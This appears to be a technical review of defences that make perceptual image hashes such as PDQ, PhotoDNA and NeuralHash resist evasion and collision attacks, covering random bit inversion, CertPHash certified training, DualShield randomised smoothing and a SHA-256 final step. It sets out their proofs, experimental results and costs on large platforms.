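All five would match without the defence. With it, even an exact copy would fail to match about one time in nine. If the inverted bits changed with every upload, a user could therefore get a known picture past the matcher by uploading it repeatedly. If the platform had also inverted bits in the stored hashes, an exact copy's hash would differ from the stored one by 46 bits on average.

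Madden and colleagues do not report how many genuine matches the defence would lose. In an appendix, they measure the effect of compression, resizing and other edits on 1,000 pictures, but only without random inversion. They report that attacks had a 0% success rate at *q* = 0.3, so they appear to have judged success by the original hashes, not the inverted ones. At that setting the defence inverts about 77 of PDQ's 256 bits, so even an unaltered picture would have exceeded the 10% change required for success if they had used the inverted hashes.

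An operator could recover most of the lost PDQ matches by raising the threshold. With *q* = 0.1, the average new distance is 0.8*d* + 25.6, so a threshold of 50 corresponds to an original distance of about 30. Unrelated pictures would remain about 128 bits away. The inversions would still add a random error equivalent to about six bits of the original distance, so copies near the threshold would match only some of the time.

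This correction is harder for the other two hashes. If a system required identical NeuralHash codes, an exact copy would match only when none of its 96 bits changed, which would happen about once in 25,000 attempts. With PhotoDNA, inverting one bit can change a number in the hash by from 1 to 128. If 0s and 1s are equally common, inverting 10% of the bits would shift an exact copy's hash by an L2 distance of about 560, more than three times the threshold of 175. The operator would have to compare PhotoDNA hashes differently or invert far fewer bits.

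### Attackers who can compute the original hash

Random inversion, like query-history detection, only disturbs attackers who depend on the service's answers, so an attacker who runs the hash function privately avoids it. Outsiders can run all three hashes, and Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel also tested a newer version of NeuralHash that appeared on Macs in early 2024. This weakens Madden and colleagues' assumption that running the hash privately is usually impossible because companies keep their hash functions secret and Apple has updated NeuralHash since researchers extracted the first version.

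Inverting bits when the altered picture arrives does not restore the match. For any PDQ hash less than 128 bits from the stored one, the formula gives a larger distance after inversion. An evading picture at a distance of 40 would move to about 58. The inversions could break some deliberate collisions, but an exact collision would still match as often as a genuine copy.

This defence therefore works only if the original hash stays secret. Noise can help against an attacker who knows the hash function if it makes the match decision more stable. For this reason, Sun and colleagues add noise to the images and take a majority vote over many comparisons.

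## A perceptual hash trained for proven robustness

Yang and colleagues designed CertPHash (USENIX Security, August 2025) to withstand attackers who know the hash function completely, which random inversion cannot do. They train a new neural network to imitate PDQ, PhotoDNA or NeuralHash, and during training they limit how far a small change to an image can move its hash. A program can then try to prove that no change below a stated size will stop a given image from matching. On a test set of photographs, it proved this for every image, with changes of up to 8 steps out of 255 in each colour value.

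Sun and colleagues re-tested two CertPHash networks in August 2026. Larger changes to an image usually prevented a match, and one of the networks matched every pair of unrelated pictures they tried.

### How to bound a network's output

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before, then usually applies a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. An image has too many possible altered versions to run the network on each one, so interval bound propagation gives each pixel a range of possible values and calculates the resulting range for every number in the network.

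Each range has a centre *μ* and a radius *r*. If a layer has weights *W* and constants *b*, then

new centre = *Wμ + b*,

new radius = *|W|r*,

where *|W|* means the weights without their minus signs. The radii add up even when the layer subtracts one number from another. For ReLU, it is enough to apply the function to both ends of the range.

Suppose a picture has only two pixels, with brightness *u* = 0.5 and *v* = 0.2, and an attacker can change each by up to 0.1. The first layer computes their sum and their difference, and the last layer subtracts the difference from the sum.

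| Number | Original value | Radius | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pixel, *u* | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Second pixel, *v* | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| Sum, *u + v* | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 to 0.9 |
| Difference, *u − v* | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Output, sum − difference | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 to 0.8 |

ReLU changes nothing here, because the sum and the difference are always positive. The output is 2*v, so its true range is 0.2 to 0.6. The calculated range is wider because the method treats the sum and the difference as independent. An output of 0.8 would need a sum of 0.9 and a difference of 0.1, but when the sum is 0.9, the difference is always 0.3.

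If the match threshold were 0.3, no attacker could evade a match, since the output can move by at most 0.2. Interval bound propagation would fail to prove this because its range allows a move of 0.4, so a missing proof doesn't mean that an attack exists. Yang and colleagues also use linear bound propagation, which needs more computation and expresses each number's limits as formulas in the pixel values. In the example, *u* would cancel out of these formulas, giving the exact range.

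In a deep network the ranges can become too wide to be useful. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, found that penalising wide ranges during training can largely solve this problem, because it produces weights that keep the ranges narrow. They had to start training with a radius of zero and increase it slowly. Computing the ranges takes about as long as running the network twice.

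They could guarantee the correct label for only about 32% of CIFAR-10 images at a change of 8/255. A hash is easier to certify against evasion because its output can change and still match, as long as it stays within the match threshold. A network that gave every image the same hash could never be evaded, but it would match everything. A no-evasion rate is therefore meaningful only alongside a collision rate.

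### How the training works

There is no single correct hash for a picture, so Yang and colleagues use the output of an existing function as the target. Let *f* be the new network, *x* an image and *y* its PDQ, PhotoDNA or NeuralHash code. Before each training step, the program may apply up to two random edits *T*, such as a rotation or a crop. The imitation error is

*‖f(T(x)) − y‖*<sub>1</sub>,

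the sum of the differences between corresponding numbers. Since the target stays the same when the picture is edited, the network learns to give edited copies the original's hash.

The complete training objective is

*L = L*<sub>evasion</sub> *+ λL*<sub>collision</sub> *+ μL*<sub>stability</sub>,

where *λ* and *μ* are now weights that set the importance of each term.

The evasion term is an upper bound on the imitation error after the worst change an attacker could make within the limit *ε*. Reducing it trains the network both to imitate the old hash and to resist evasion. Ordinary adversarial training uses altered images found by running attacks, which may miss the worst one.

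For the collision term, the program calculates a lower bound *B* on the distance between the hashes of different images after an attack. With a match threshold of *t*, the term is

*L*<sub>collision</sub> = max(0, *t − B*).

For a threshold of 90, a lower bound of 70 gives a penalty of 20, while a lower bound of 91 gives none. The training therefore does not reward pushing hashes much further apart than the threshold, although unrelated PDQ codes differ by 128 bits on average. As Yang and colleagues write the formula, *B* is also an average over pairs, so some pairs could be closer than the threshold without any penalty.

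The stability term adapts two penalties from *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (2021). One penalises ranges that become too wide as they pass through the layers. The other penalises very unequal contributions from the numbers that ReLU keeps and those it sets to zero. Yang and colleagues use this term only while they increase the attack limit, and reduce its weight to zero by the end of that phase. For photographs, the phase lasts 80 of the 160 passes through the training data.

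Leaving out the collision term led to many false matches. Without the stability term, the network recognised far fewer cropped and mirrored copies. The complete training took about six hours on one graphics processor, compared with just over an hour for ordinary training. Once trained, the network takes no longer to compute a hash than an ordinary network of the same size.

### The forward proof, from images to hashes

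To certify an image against evasion, the program calculates the range of each number in the hash over all changes to the image within the limit. It then adds up the largest possible distances from the original hash at each position. If the total is within the match threshold, no change within the limit can prevent a match.

The certified no-evasion rate is the share of test images for which this proof works. The table gives the rates for 10,000 COCO photographs at 64 by 64 pixels. The networks imitate PhotoDNA, with a threshold of 1,800.

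| Training | Change up to 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 97.40% | 57.28% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial training at 8/255 | 99.96% | 97.44% | 40.66% | 0.01% |
| CertPHash at 1/255 | 100% | 100% | 93.93% | 79.51% |
| CertPHash at 8/255 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At 8/255, the program could certify just one of the 10,000 images with the adversarially trained network. Some of the other 9,999 may also be safe from evasion, because the program's ranges may be much wider than the true ones. CertPHash's certified rate reflects both that it is harder to attack and that it is easier to analyse.

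The certified rate also depends on the size of change used in training. For a network that imitated PDQ on MNIST digits, the rate at 8/255 was 99.90% after training at 8/255. After training at 2/255, the rate was 91.68% at 4/255 and zero at 8/255.

### The backward proof, from a hash to images

For collisions, Yang and colleagues work backwards from a hash to the images that could produce it. The set of these images is the preimage. *PREMAP* (2024), a paper on approximating preimages, defines it within a chosen region *C*. For a set of outputs *O*, it is

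{*x* in *C* : *f(x)* is in *O*}.

Here *O* contains every hash within the match threshold of a given hash, so the preimage contains every matching image in the region.

For two-pixel pictures whose first pixel is at least as bright as the second, the output is 2*v*. With a match threshold of 0.1, such a picture matches the original if its output is between 0.3 and 0.5, so *v* must be between 0.15 and 0.25. Another picture, with *v* = 0.4, has the hash 0.8, and the pictures that match it have *v* between 0.35 and 0.45. The two preimages do not overlap, so none of these pictures can match both.

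Together with the forward proof, this rules out a deliberate collision. If an attacker makes a small change to the second picture, the forward proof guarantees that the changed picture still matches the second picture's hash, so it cannot also match the first picture's hash.

Computing the exact preimage of a real network is usually infeasible, so Yang and colleagues compute a larger set that is guaranteed to contain it. They use INVPROP, a method introduced in *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023). INVPROP can find lower and upper limits on the value of each pixel in any matching image. If the enclosing sets for two hashes do not overlap, neither do the preimages.

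The backward proof is much harder than the forward proof because it starts with nearly all possible images, while the forward proof starts with a narrow range for each pixel. The first ranges for the inner layers are therefore almost useless. INVPROP uses the known output to narrow them, then repeats the process, because a narrower range in one layer can help narrow the ranges in every other layer. In a test on a control problem, repeating the process reduced the volume of the enclosing set by a factor of about 10,000.

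Yang and colleagues could run the backward proof only on MNIST, with a four-layer network that imitated PDQ. The certified no-collision rate was 95.41% at a threshold of 90, compared with 0% for the undefended and adversarially trained networks.

This rate leaves out pairs whose hashes match before any attack, so it does not measure accidental collisions. To get usable limits, Yang and colleagues also searched only for images that differ from each digit by at most 96 steps at every pixel. A deliberate collision normally starts from a picture that looks different from the target, and such a picture would usually fall outside that range.

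The restricted search also makes the results hard to interpret. MNIST pixels are mostly black or white, so two digits usually differ by more than 192 steps at some pixel. When they do, the regions around them cannot overlap, whatever the network does. Yang and colleagues attribute the other networks' 0% rates to loose bounds, but even the loosest bounds within these regions should have separated most pairs.

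The forward proof can rule out some collisions, including on photographs, without computing any preimages. If an attack can move a hash by at most 1,800, and the original hash is more than 3,600 from an entry on the reference list, then by the triangle inequality the altered picture's hash remains more than 1,800 from that entry. A platform could check this for each entry. Yang and colleagues do not report how many pairs of photographs are more than 3,600 apart.

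### Attacks by the designers

Yang and colleagues also attacked the networks directly, with full knowledge of their weights. They measured the changes to the images by L2 norm, although they had trained the networks with a limit on the change to each colour value. They chose changes large enough for the attack to succeed almost every time on the undefended network, and allowed up to 100 steps per attack.

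| Network | Evasion, COCO | Collision, COCO | Evasion, MNIST | Collision, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 89.24% | 89.75% | 99.12% | 100% |
| Adversarial training | 68.80% | 21.73% | 19.60% | 56.99% |
| CertPHash at 8/255 | 1.01% | 18.69% | 0% | 21.36% |

On photographs, CertPHash resisted evasion much better than adversarial training did, but collisions only slightly better. The perturbation size used in training again mattered, and 54.57% of evasion attacks still succeeded when CertPHash was trained at 1/255.

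The evasion test on photographs used changes barely larger than those the proof covered. The largest change to any colour value averaged 0.035, or about 9 steps out of 255, and the proof had already ruled out evasion for changes of up to 8 steps. The 1.01% evasion success rate is therefore unsurprising and gives little indication of how the hash would perform against larger changes.

For collisions, the typical change was about 25 steps per value. The attacker tried to match the closest hash in the test set. A platform's reference list may have millions of entries, so the closest hash would often be nearer and easier to match.

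In another experiment, Yang and colleagues trained a network on explicit pictures and celebrity faces, then tried to alter each of 6,000 faces to match the nearest of 6,000 explicit pictures. With a perturbation limit of 8/255 in training, the attack succeeded for 0.04% of faces when each pixel value could change by up to 16 steps, and for 21.28% when it could change by up to 32.

### Recognising ordinary copies

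A robust hash must also recognise copies that people have edited innocently. Yang and colleagues tested 16 types of edit on COCO photographs, including rotations, crops, colour changes and compression.

The mean ROC-AUC, where 1 is perfect, was 0.98 for CertPHash, 0.93 for PhotoDNA, 0.92 for PDQ and 0.84 for NeuralHash. CertPHash was trained on many of these edits. It did best on moderate edits. Its ROC-AUC was over 0.99 when a crop kept more than 48 of the 64 pixels along each side, but 0.84 when the crop kept only 32.

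These results come from the network trained at 1/255, not the one with 100% certified robustness at 8/255. The difference may be small, since on explicit pictures and faces the two versions scored 0.914 and 0.911. Training at 4/255 or 8/255 slightly increased false matches on COCO.

A mean of 0.98 is still low for a large reference list, because in 2% of comparisons an unrelated pair is at least as close as a picture and its edited copy. In a list of a million entries, about 20,000 unrelated entries would on average be at least as close to an edited copy as the original is, though extreme edits account for much of this.

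The ROC-AUC also does not depend on the match threshold, so a hash can have a high ROC-AUC and still have a very high collision rate at the threshold a platform uses. Suppose the hashes of all edited copies were 200 from their originals and those of all unrelated pictures were 1,500 apart. The ROC-AUC would be a perfect 1, but at a threshold of 1,800 every pair of unrelated pictures would also match.

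### The re-test in 2026

Sun and colleagues, in their work on certification by random noise, tested two CertPHash networks, one imitating PhotoDNA and one imitating PDQ. They attacked each network at three L2-norm limits, using 100 images each from ImageNet, COCO and an AI-generated set.

| | PhotoDNA version | PDQ version |
|---|---|---|
| White-box evasion, L2 limit 40 | 82.7% | 84.7% |
| White-box evasion, L2 limit 90 | 100% | 99.3% |
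| White-box evasion, L2 limit 180 | 100% | 100% |
| Black-box evasion, all limits | 0% | 0% |
| Unrelated pairs that match | 5.9% | 100% |

White-box attacks succeeded about 94% of the time on average. This does not contradict the proofs, because the attacks changed the images far more than the certified limits. Sun and colleagues also ran their own forward proofs. For changes with an L2 norm of up to 0.2, they certified 98.3% of images with the PhotoDNA version and none with the PDQ version.

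The largest attacks also damaged the images badly. Average SSIM was about 0.62 at the lowest limit, 0.33 at the middle one and 0.17 at the highest. The 82.7% success rate at the lowest limit is therefore the most relevant to a hidden attack, though an SSIM of 0.62 already means considerable distortion.

The black-box result is encouraging for a platform that keeps its network secret. The attacker could make 1,500 queries per image and saw the exact distance between the hashes each time, which is more than an ordinary user would learn. Under the same conditions, attacks on NeuralHash succeeded 35.2% of the time on average. The PDQ version's result is less meaningful because that network matches every unrelated picture, which makes it hard to evade.

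Sun and colleagues also tested the hash from *DINOHash*, an open-source project that uses features from the image-recognition network DINOv2. It had no collisions in the sample, but white-box attacks evaded it every time and black-box attacks did so in 15.6% of attempts.

### Why the results differ

Yang and colleagues found an evasion rate of 1.01% on photographs, while Sun and colleagues found at least 82.7%. The PhotoDNA versions compare as follows:

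| | Yang and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Picture size | 64 by 64 | 512 by 512 |
| L2 norm of the change | 3.7 | up to 40, 90 or 180 |
| Typical change per colour value | about 9 steps | up to about 12, 26 or 52 steps |
| Attack effort | up to 100 steps | up to 300 steps, from three starting points |
| Match threshold | total difference of 1,800 | 20% of the bits |

The L2 norms exaggerate the difference between the attacks, because a picture of 512 by 512 pixels has 64 times as many values as one of 64 by 64. If the matcher shrinks the larger picture to 64 by 64 by averaging, a change with an L2 norm of 40 falls to at most 5. The smallest attack in the re-test was therefore at most about a third larger than the designers' own. The extra effort and the different threshold probably also contributed.

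Sun and colleagues may also have tested a different network. Yang and colleagues have published several trained models, and Sun and colleagues do not state the training limit of the one they used. If it was 1/255, the gap would be much smaller, because the designers themselves measured an evasion rate of 54.57% for that model.

The threshold does not explain the PDQ version's collision rate. Sun and colleagues' threshold of 20% allows 51 differing bits, which is stricter than the 90 Yang and colleagues used and should produce fewer collisions. The training data is a more likely cause. Yang and colleagues certified their PDQ version on handwritten digits, so if Sun and colleagues used that model, it had not been trained on photographs.

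Rounding could also have removed differences between the hashes. The network is trained on sums of differences between continuous outputs, but a threshold in bits requires zeros and ones. If one hash had outputs of 0.05 at all 256 positions and the other had 0.45, the differences would add up to about 102, above the threshold of 90. But all the outputs would round to 0, so the codes would be identical.

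Both explanations fit the PhotoDNA version less well, because its training photographs resemble those in the re-test. But a high collision rate may not be inherent to the method. In the experiment with explicit pictures, none of the 6,000 faces matched its target after changes of up to 4 steps per value. If Yang and colleagues did not exclude faces that matched before any changes, then none matched those targets by accident either.

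### Use on a large platform

A collision rate of 5.9% per pair is far too high for a reference list. With a million entries, an unrelated upload would match about 59,000 of them on average. To wrongly flag only 0.001% of uploads against such a list, a platform would need a collision rate of about one in 100 billion pairs.

The re-test was also too small to establish whether any hash meets this standard. Sun and colleagues compared 2,000 pairs drawn from 100 pictures. Even if all the pairs had been independent and none had matched, the true rate could have been as high as 0.15%. An operator would need to test billions of pairs at the intended threshold, including pictures that share a subject and a layout, then repeat the forward proof at the same threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces collisions, but it also reduces the number of images the program can certify.

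Switching to CertPHash would also require the organisations that hold the original images to rehash their entire collections and distribute new lists, and to repeat this whenever somebody retrained the network. The proofs concern the distance between two outputs of the new network, so they do not apply if a platform compares its uploads with old PDQ or PhotoDNA hashes.

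## Noise at matching time and changes before publication

Sun and colleagues proposed DualShield in August 2026. Unlike CertPHash, it keeps the existing hash network and changes the steps around it. The platform adds random noise to both the upload and the reference picture, compares their hashes, and repeats this thousands of times with new noise. The majority result decides whether the two match. Where possible, the platform also alters a picture slightly before publication, a step called hardening, to make it harder to change later copies so that they no longer match.

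Sun and colleagues tested DualShield on eight neural-network hashes and three sets of pictures. The table gives the average success rates of evasion attacks.

| Attacker | No defence | Noise alone | Noise and hardening |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | 98.6% | 43.8% | 11.8% |
| Black-box | 20.6% | 18.0% | 1.3% |

Noise alone more than halves the success of white-box attacks but hardly affects black-box ones. Most of the remaining protection comes from hardening, which nobody can apply to a picture already in circulation.

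### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing takes a vote over noisy copies of an image. If most pictures close to an evading image still match, the vote will usually restore the correct decision. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved how large a change such a vote can withstand when the system is a classifier.

DualShield first resizes each picture to 512 by 512 pixels, with colour values between 0 and 1. The noise follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation *σ* of 0.10, or about 25 on a 0-to-255 colour scale. Two hashes match if at most 20% of their bits differ. The program makes 100 noisy comparisons to find the majority decision, then 5,000 more to estimate how large the majority is.

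Madden and colleagues also use randomness, but they flip bits of the finished hash and do not take a vote. *RetrievalGuard* (2022), an earlier certified method for image search, points out that ordinary smoothing cannot be applied directly to finding the nearest picture in a collection. DualShield makes a yes-or-no decision about one pair at a time, so the proof for classifiers applies.

### How the vote gives a proof

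Let *p* be the probability that a noisy comparison gives a match. An attacker changes the upload by *δ*, which moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies by a distance *‖δ‖*. If this distance is small compared with *σ*, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the share of copies that match cannot fall far. The proof calculates the largest possible fall:

1. Many different matchers could give a match with probability *p* before the attack. In the worst case, the boundary between match and non-match is a flat plane at right angles to the attacker's change.
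2. In the direction of the change, the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*. If a share *p* of the copies is on the matching side, the plane must be *σΦ⁻¹(p)* from the centre. Here *Φ⁻¹(p)* is the number of standard deviations above the mean that has a share *p* of a normal distribution below it.
3. The majority still matches until the centre of the cloud reaches the plane. No change smaller than *R = σΦ⁻¹(p)* can therefore reverse the decision.

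The proof assumes nothing about the hash function, so smoothing could also be used with PDQ or PhotoDNA. Nobody can calculate *p* exactly for a real network, so the program uses a lower bound that is correct with 99.9% confidence.

Suppose 4,900 of the 5,000 noisy comparisons give a match. The observed share is 98%, and the lower bound is about 97.3%. *Φ⁻¹(0.973)* is about 1.93, so the certified radius is 0.10 × 1.93 ≈ 0.19.

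| Noisy comparisons that match | Lower bound on *p* | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 of 5,000 | 78.2% | 0.08 |
| 4,900 of 5,000 | 97.3% | 0.19 |
| 5,000 of 5,000 | 99.86% | 0.299 |

The guarantee applies to the majority over all possible noise, but a real vote uses a limited sample. After a change just below the certified radius, *p* may be only slightly above one half, and a vote of 100 samples could go either way. An attacker could also get a new vote by uploading the same picture again. For a pair with a radius of 0.299, a change of 0.26 leaves *p* at 65% or more, and a vote of 100 samples would fail at most about once in a thousand attempts.

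### A ceiling set by the number of samples

Even if all 5,000 comparisons match, the program can't rule out that about 0.14% of other noisy copies would fail, so the largest radius it can certify is 0.2993. With noise and hardening, seven of the eight hashes average this maximum, and NeuralHash averages 0.2987. The results are nearly identical because the sample size limits the radius, so they are little evidence of which hash is more robust.

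Even the PDQ version of CertPHash, which matches every unrelated pair, reaches 0.2993. Using ten times as many samples would raise the ceiling only to about 0.36.

With noise alone, the hashes differ more. The mean radius is 0.169 for NeuralHash, 0.215 for SSCD (a network built for copy detection) and 0.269 for DINOHash. The program could not certify 36% of genuine NeuralHash pairs even at a radius of 0.1. In each of those pairs, at least about one in seven noisy comparisons failed to match. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, describe this as a general limit of smoothing, which usually gives useful certificates only if the network was trained on noisy images. DualShield leaves the network unchanged, so it is limited by how well the network already tolerates noise.

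### Why the certified radius is far below the attack sizes

Sun and colleagues certify robustness to changes of about 0.3 but test attacks of 40, 90 and 180. All are L2 norms on the same scale, measured over the 786,432 colour values of a 512 by 512 picture. The smallest attack is more than 130 times the size of the certified change. Spread evenly, the certified change shifts each colour value by about 0.09 steps out of 255, while the smallest attack shifts it by about 12.

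Ordinary image files store colour values in whole steps. Within a radius of 0.3, an attacker could change at most about 5,800 values by one step each, less than 1% of the total. Rounding a resized picture's values to whole steps would typically change it by about 1.0, which is more than the certificate covers.

DualShield can stop much larger attacks than its proof covers because real networks are usually less fragile than the worst case in the proof. The noise has an L2 norm of about 89, close to the middle attack size. A hash that matches under nearly all random changes of that size may still fail under a carefully chosen one, and the proof must cover that case.

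More noise would increase the certified radius, but to certify a change of 40 with 5,000 samples, *σ* would have to be about 13, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1. Cohen and colleagues show that larger pictures can tolerate more noise. If a network first averages a 512 by 512 picture down to 64 by 64, only an eighth of the noise remains. Even with eight times as much noise, the largest certifiable radius would be only about 2.4.

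### Altering a picture before publication

Hardening moves a picture away from the points where small changes flip its hash bits. The program adjusts the picture in 200 small steps. At each step, it estimates how well noisy and deliberately altered copies match, then changes the picture to increase the margin by which they match. It also penalises matches with unrelated pictures. No colour value may change by more than 16 out of 255. The platform then publishes the hardened picture and uses it as the reference, so an attacker has to start from that version.

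Earlier researchers used similar changes for other purposes. *Preemptive Image Robustification for Protecting Users against Man-in-the-Middle Adversarial Attacks* (2021) alters an image so that a later attack is less likely to change the label a classifier gives it. *Active Image Indexing* (Fernandez, Douze and colleagues, 2022) alters pictures to make them easier to find in a large collection, not to defend against deliberate evasion. It improved one measure of retrieval by 40% after ordinary edits.

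An attacker might try to undo the hardening. *Minimal Cascade Gradient Smoothing for Fast Transferable Preemptive Adversarial Defense* (2024) reports that, in tests on classifiers, someone with full access to the model can largely reverse such a change. Sun and colleagues report no such test. In their system, undoing the change would not affect the stored reference, so it is unclear how much it would help the attacker.

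### Results by attack size

These are the average success rates across the eight hashes at each limit on the L2 norm.

| Attack and limit | No defence | Noise alone | Noise and hardening |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box, 40 | 95.9% | 25.5% | 0.1% |
| White-box, 90 | 99.9% | 45.1% | 4.6% |
| White-box, 180 | 100% | 60.8% | 30.8% |
| Black-box, 40 | 11.1% | 8.0% | 0% |
| Black-box, 90 | 17.2% | 14.8% | 0% |
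| Black-box, 180 | 33.5% | 31.1% | 3.9% |

As in the CertPHash re-test, the results at a limit of 40 matter most for hidden evasion. With both parts of the defence in place, no white-box attack at that limit succeeded against seven of the hashes. The exception was SimDINO, which takes its codes from a pretrained network, where 0.7% of attacks succeeded. At a limit of 180, 98.3% of attacks on SimDINO and 60% of those on NeuralHash succeeded.

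The averages include the two CertPHash networks. One of them matches everything, and no attack on either succeeded once Sun and colleagues added noise. Excluding them raises the average white-box success rate against noise alone from 43.8% to 58.4%. At the smallest limit, the average is 34%, with 43.7% for NeuralHash and 64.7% for SimDINO.

The true rates could be higher still. Sun and colleagues call their attacks adaptive and test each altered picture with fresh noise, but they do not say whether the attacker accounted for the noise while making the picture. Cohen and colleagues did account for it when they attacked their own smoothed classifier, averaging across 1,000 noisy copies at every step. The figures for noise alone may come from pictures made to fool the undefended matcher, since Sun and colleagues describe attacks only on the original system and on the complete defence.

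### The cost to ordinary copies and published pictures

Sun and colleagues also measured how often ordinary edits prevented a match. The next table shows the average rate across seven kinds of edit, each at its mildest setting, and the SSIM between the original and hardened pictures.

| Hash | Missed, no defence | Missed, noise alone | Missed, noise and hardening | SSIM after hardening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
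| NeuralHash | 0% | 12.7% | 7.7% | 0.74 |
| DINOHash | 0.5% | 3.8% | 2.8% | 0.70 |
| HybridHash | 0% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.73 |
| SSCD | 0.5% | 13.4% | 23.6% | 0.68 |
| SimDINO | 0.1% | 4.3% | 8.9% | 0.64 |
| ViT2Hash | 0.1% | 2.2% | 3.9% | 0.63 |
| CertPHash, PhotoDNA version | 0.8% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.92 |
| CertPHash, PDQ version | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.99 |

With both parts of the defence, SSCD missed 79.3% of copies cropped to 90% of their width and height, and 69% of those rotated by two degrees. Anyone can make such edits without knowing how the hash works. Noise alone made NeuralHash miss 24.5% of the cropped copies and 21.8% of the rotated ones, though it missed none without the noise. JPEG compression caused hardly any misses.

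Sun and colleagues tested these edits one at a time, but pictures online often go through several. *PREEMPT* (2026) tested protections applied before publication and found that most of the loss comes with the first edit to a picture's content. It also found that protections with similar results after one edit can differ after several.

The SSIM scores suggest that hardening is perceptible for most hashes, although Sun and colleagues describe it as imperceptible. Compared with its original, a picture hardened for ViT2Hash scores 0.63, about the same as one altered by the smallest white-box attack on an undefended hash (about 0.62). They acknowledge visible changes in texture for DINOHash and HybridHash. A publisher could reduce these changes with weaker hardening, but this would also give less protection.

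### Pictures already in circulation

For known abuse images, only the figures for noise alone apply, because offenders already have unaltered copies. An organisation that holds the originals could try hardening only its stored references, but Sun and colleagues did not test this. Hardening better suits photographers, news agencies and AI image services, which can alter a picture before releasing it, though it protects less if an unaltered version leaks.

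DualShield adds noise to the reference picture before hashing it, so a platform that holds only hashes cannot use it as designed. The proof would also work if noise were added only to the upload, because the reference would then be a fixed part of the matcher. A platform could then use its existing hashes, but the published success rates are for noise on both pictures.

### The cost of searching a long list

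The 5,100 noisy comparisons are for a single pair, so checking one upload against a reference list of a million pictures would need 5.1 billion. If the program hashed the reference again with new noise for each comparison, and each hash took an assumed one millisecond, a single processor would need about 59 days per upload.

An operator could save most of this work by hashing 5,100 noisy copies of each upload once and comparing them with the whole list. It could also store noisy hashes of the references in advance, which would take about 61 gigabytes for a million pictures with 96-bit codes. However, the noise on the references would then be fixed, and an attacker who obtained the stored hashes could prepare for them. Hashing the noisy copies would still take about 5.1 seconds per upload. At 100 million uploads a day, this alone would occupy about 5,900 processors.

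A platform that only needs a decision could use 100 noisy copies, which would reduce the number of processors to about 120. If all 100 comparisons matched, they would still certify a radius of 0.15, which is half as large but takes about a fiftieth of the computation.

The platform could also use the ordinary hash to find a few likely candidates, then apply the noisy comparison only to those. But if an attacker changed a picture enough for the first search to miss it, the picture would never reach the vote, and the certificate does not cover that search. A looser threshold for candidates would make this harder but require more comparisons.

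Researchers are trying to reduce the computation that smoothing requires. *RRISE* (2026) describes repeated sampling as still an obstacle where response time matters. Lin and colleagues replace most of the noisy runs with an approximate calculation, which cuts the computation per image by nearly a factor of ten and runs up to 494 times faster on small devices. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026), Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski reduce the certification step from 1,950 runs to one. At a radius of 0.14, their method certified 56% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 70% for ordinary smoothing.

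The certificate of Zargarbashi and colleagues that needs less computation limits the average rate of wrong approvals to a chosen maximum, which they set at 5%. It gives no guarantee for a particular picture, so an attacker who can choose the most vulnerable pictures could get wrong approvals more often than that. Both methods are for classifiers, so a platform would have to adapt and test them for matching.

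### Deliberate collisions and independent tests

The attacks on DualShield all aim at evasion. Sun and colleagues measured the rate of accidental collisions, which stayed at or near zero for most hashes but rose from 0.05% to 0.30% for HybridHash. They did not try to force an unrelated picture to match, and they list stronger adaptive attacks and collision attacks as future work.

In principle, the proof also covers a non-match. If nearly all noisy comparisons between an upload and a reference fail to match, no change below the certified radius can make most of them match. But protection against collisions requires a certified non-match for every entry on the list. The program's 99.9% confidence applies to each pair separately, so with a million entries, up to about 1,000 certificates could be wrong. Evasion is easier to certify because only the pair containing the original picture matters.

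Hardening might make deliberate collisions easier, because it widens the range of altered copies that are meant to match the reference. The penalty for matching unrelated pictures works against this, but Sun and colleagues do not describe altering those pictures to cause a match.

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent test of DualShield. The most useful test would attempt both evasion and collision against the vote itself, using noise alone and pictures already in circulation.

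## A SHA-256 step at the end of NeuralHash

Bhatia and Meng proposed adding a step, SHA-at-the-End, that needs almost no extra computation. The system computes the 96-bit NeuralHash code as before, passes it through SHA-256, and uses only the resulting digest. In their experiments, this largely stopped attackers from altering a picture to bring its code closer to a chosen one, and stopped them from guessing what a picture shows from its hash. They acknowledge that it has no effect on evasion. If a system already requires identical codes for a match, the step changes no match decisions, so exact collisions also remain possible.

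### What happens when two pictures are blended

The step addresses a weakness that Bhatia and Meng found by blending pairs of pictures. For two pictures *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>, the blend is a weighted average of their pixels:

*I*<sub>α</sub> = *αx*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − *α*)*x*<sub>2</sub>.

They measured the similarity of two codes as the share of bits that agree, which is about 0.5 for unrelated pictures. As the blend moved from one picture to the other, its similarity to the first fell and its similarity to the second rose, both almost linearly. The average over many pairs from ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, showed the same pattern.

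Bhatia and Meng report this as a measurement and do not derive it, but NeuralHash's final stage offers a likely explanation. Each hash bit records which side of a random plane the network's description of the picture falls on. Such a plane separates two descriptions with a probability equal to the angle between them divided by 180°. Suppose that the descriptions of two unrelated pictures are equally long and at right angles, and that blending the pictures blends their descriptions in the same proportion. If the second picture makes up a share *s* of the blend, the expected number of bits that differ from the first picture's code is

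96 × arctan(*s*/(1 − *s*)) / 180°.

| Share of the second picture | Differing bits, by the formula | Differing bits, in exact proportion |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| 25% | 9.8 | 12 |
| 50% | 24 | 24 |
| 75% | 38.2 | 36 |
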